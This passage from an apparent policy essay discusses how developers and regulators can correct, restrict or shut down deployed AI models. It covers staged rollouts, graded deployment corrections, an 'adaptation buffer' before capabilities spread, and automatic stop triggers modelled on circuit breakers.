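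Some problems remain even with a staged rollout. Volunteers are likely to be more skilled than the general public, and a test with adults reveals little about children. The underlying model may change before the last stage. A rare catastrophe will almost certainly not happen among 200,000 people in a month, so its absence is very weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Plans for pulling a model back

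A staged rollout ends, and problems go on appearing after it. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, proposed that developers prepare for this as cybersecurity teams prepare for intrusions. They list five kinds of correction, from mild to severe:

1. Restrict particular users, by blocking some or keeping access only for an approved list.
2. Limit how often people can use the model.
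3. Remove or filter particular abilities, such as browsing the web or writing certain kinds of code.
4. Prohibit particular uses, for example in critical infrastructure.
5. Shut the model down.

One plan for correcting a deployed AI model has four stages. The company first decides which events will trigger which correction, who may order it, and what customers will use in the meantime. It then monitors the model, carries out the correction when a trigger occurs, and afterward repairs the model and reviews what happened.

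Each stage shortens part of the response time. Monitoring speeds up detection. Preparation speeds up the decision, because the debate over what counts as serious has already happened. Milder corrections make it easier to act on thin evidence, since an unnecessary filter disrupts users much less than an unnecessary shutdown. The American order against Claude Fable 5 barred only foreign nationals, but without a milder option it became a shutdown for everyone.

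O'Brien and colleagues borrow the idea of shared authority from Toyota, where any worker on the assembly line could pull a cord to pause production. In an AI company, that might let a night-shift analyst limit a model without first getting an executive's approval. They also recommend fixed fallbacks, such as an older model or a human operator, for customers who need uninterrupted service.

Experience suggests that companies can move quickly when little depends on the product. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. Neither had many users who depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more as other businesses build on their models, and that a careful company will lose customers to a careless one. They suggest that governments could require response plans, as they do for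 nuclear and chemical plants, and punish companies that ignore their plans.

Those requirements should include drills, because a written plan doesn't show how long compliance takes. Meta could have learned from a drill that five working days would be too few to confirm its halt in Brazil.

As O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, all this works only while the developer controls access to the model.

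### Using the delay before a capability spreads

Even if nobody can recall a model, governments can use the time before its abilities become common. The first model able to help a novice attack a power grid will be expensive and probably private, but other developers will reproduce the ability more cheaply. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls the time in between an "adaptation buffer". During this period, governments can see what attackers will soon be able to do and prepare for it.

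For cyberattacks, preparation could mean helping utilities rework their defences and building the newest models into security software before attackers get equivalent ones. For biological weapons, Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, broader vaccines, stockpiles of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She presents these as sketches and leaves the details to specialists.

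The alternative is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading at all. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* describes what this took for nuclear weapons, including an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those controls were somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Toner argues that AI has no such bottleneck once an ability is cheap, so controls would have to reach ever smaller actors and would still fail. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) makes the same point about falling development costs and calls for governments to adapt society to harmful uses as well as control models.

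Toner supports better forecasts and short delays in releasing new abilities openly, because both lengthen the buffer between a leading model gaining an ability and that ability becoming widely available. But the buffer is short. The best downloadable models now trail the leading ones by months, while the EU's new limit for an ordinary cross-border privacy investigation is 15 months. Security teams can patch software within months. Developing new vaccines and rebuilding utility networks take years, so that work has to start from a forecast, before any model has the relevant ability.

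Toner concedes that a buffer could be too short if several threats arrive at once. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. She is much less confident that adaptation would help if developers lost control of a model, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with systems more capable than themselves.

### Stops agreed in advance

Halting a frontier training run would require agreeing on triggers and responses in advance, as other industries already do. O'Brien and colleagues cite nuclear reactors, which shut down automatically when sensors detect a fault, and stock exchanges. American exchanges pause trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, pause again at 13% and close for the day at 20%. Nobody has to judge whether the panic is justified, and traders know beforehand when the market will reopen.

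A chatbot could have a similar trigger. Suppose a safe service receives an average of one report of serious harm a day by chance, and the company must limit the service to a small group of users whenever six reports arrive in one day. A safe service would trigger that limit about once in four and a half years. The invented service, with one in ten of its harms reported, would more likely than not trigger it by day 10, after about 170 harms. If the same reports instead started an 11-day decision process, the total would be several times higher.

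The example depends on a known background rate, which a new product doesn't have, though a staged rollout is one way to measure it. Six people who dislike a company could also abuse the trigger by sending false reports, so someone has to check the reports within hours, and the limit should expire unless the regulator renews it. Triggers based on a technical event, such as a model under test reaching the open internet, are harder to fake and less open to dispute.

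Automatic stops work only for events that a company can define in advance and a machine can detect. O'Brien and colleagues would therefore also keep a manual trigger for harms that no one has foreseen. Regulators likewise need a general emergency power as well as any list of agreed events.

The required response times range from seconds to years, and for several kinds of harm the response must come before launch. Figures in days come from the illustrative service.

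| Kind of harm | Response time it requires | Tools that can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional serious harm to users of a growing service | About 24 days from launch; 5 days if it opens to 20 million existing users | Incident reports to the regulator, urgent order, agreed trigger that limits use |
| Personal data used to train a model | Before training starts | Advance notice, pre-launch review, advisory opinion; urgent order if the start date is public |
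| Fake intimate images and leaked private data | Minutes to hours | Filters and limits built in before launch; an order only protects later victims |
| Effects that build up over years | Months to detect; an ordinary investigation is then quick enough | Staged rollout with testers chosen by lot, comparison groups, long-term studies |
| A single catastrophe | Before release; seconds to minutes after a near miss | Testing before release, secure containment, automatic stop |
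| Misuse of published weights | Before publication | Testing and delay before publication; no order works afterwards |
| Misuse of an ability that is becoming cheap | Within the months before it spreads | Software patches, DNA screening, stockpiles, crisis plans |
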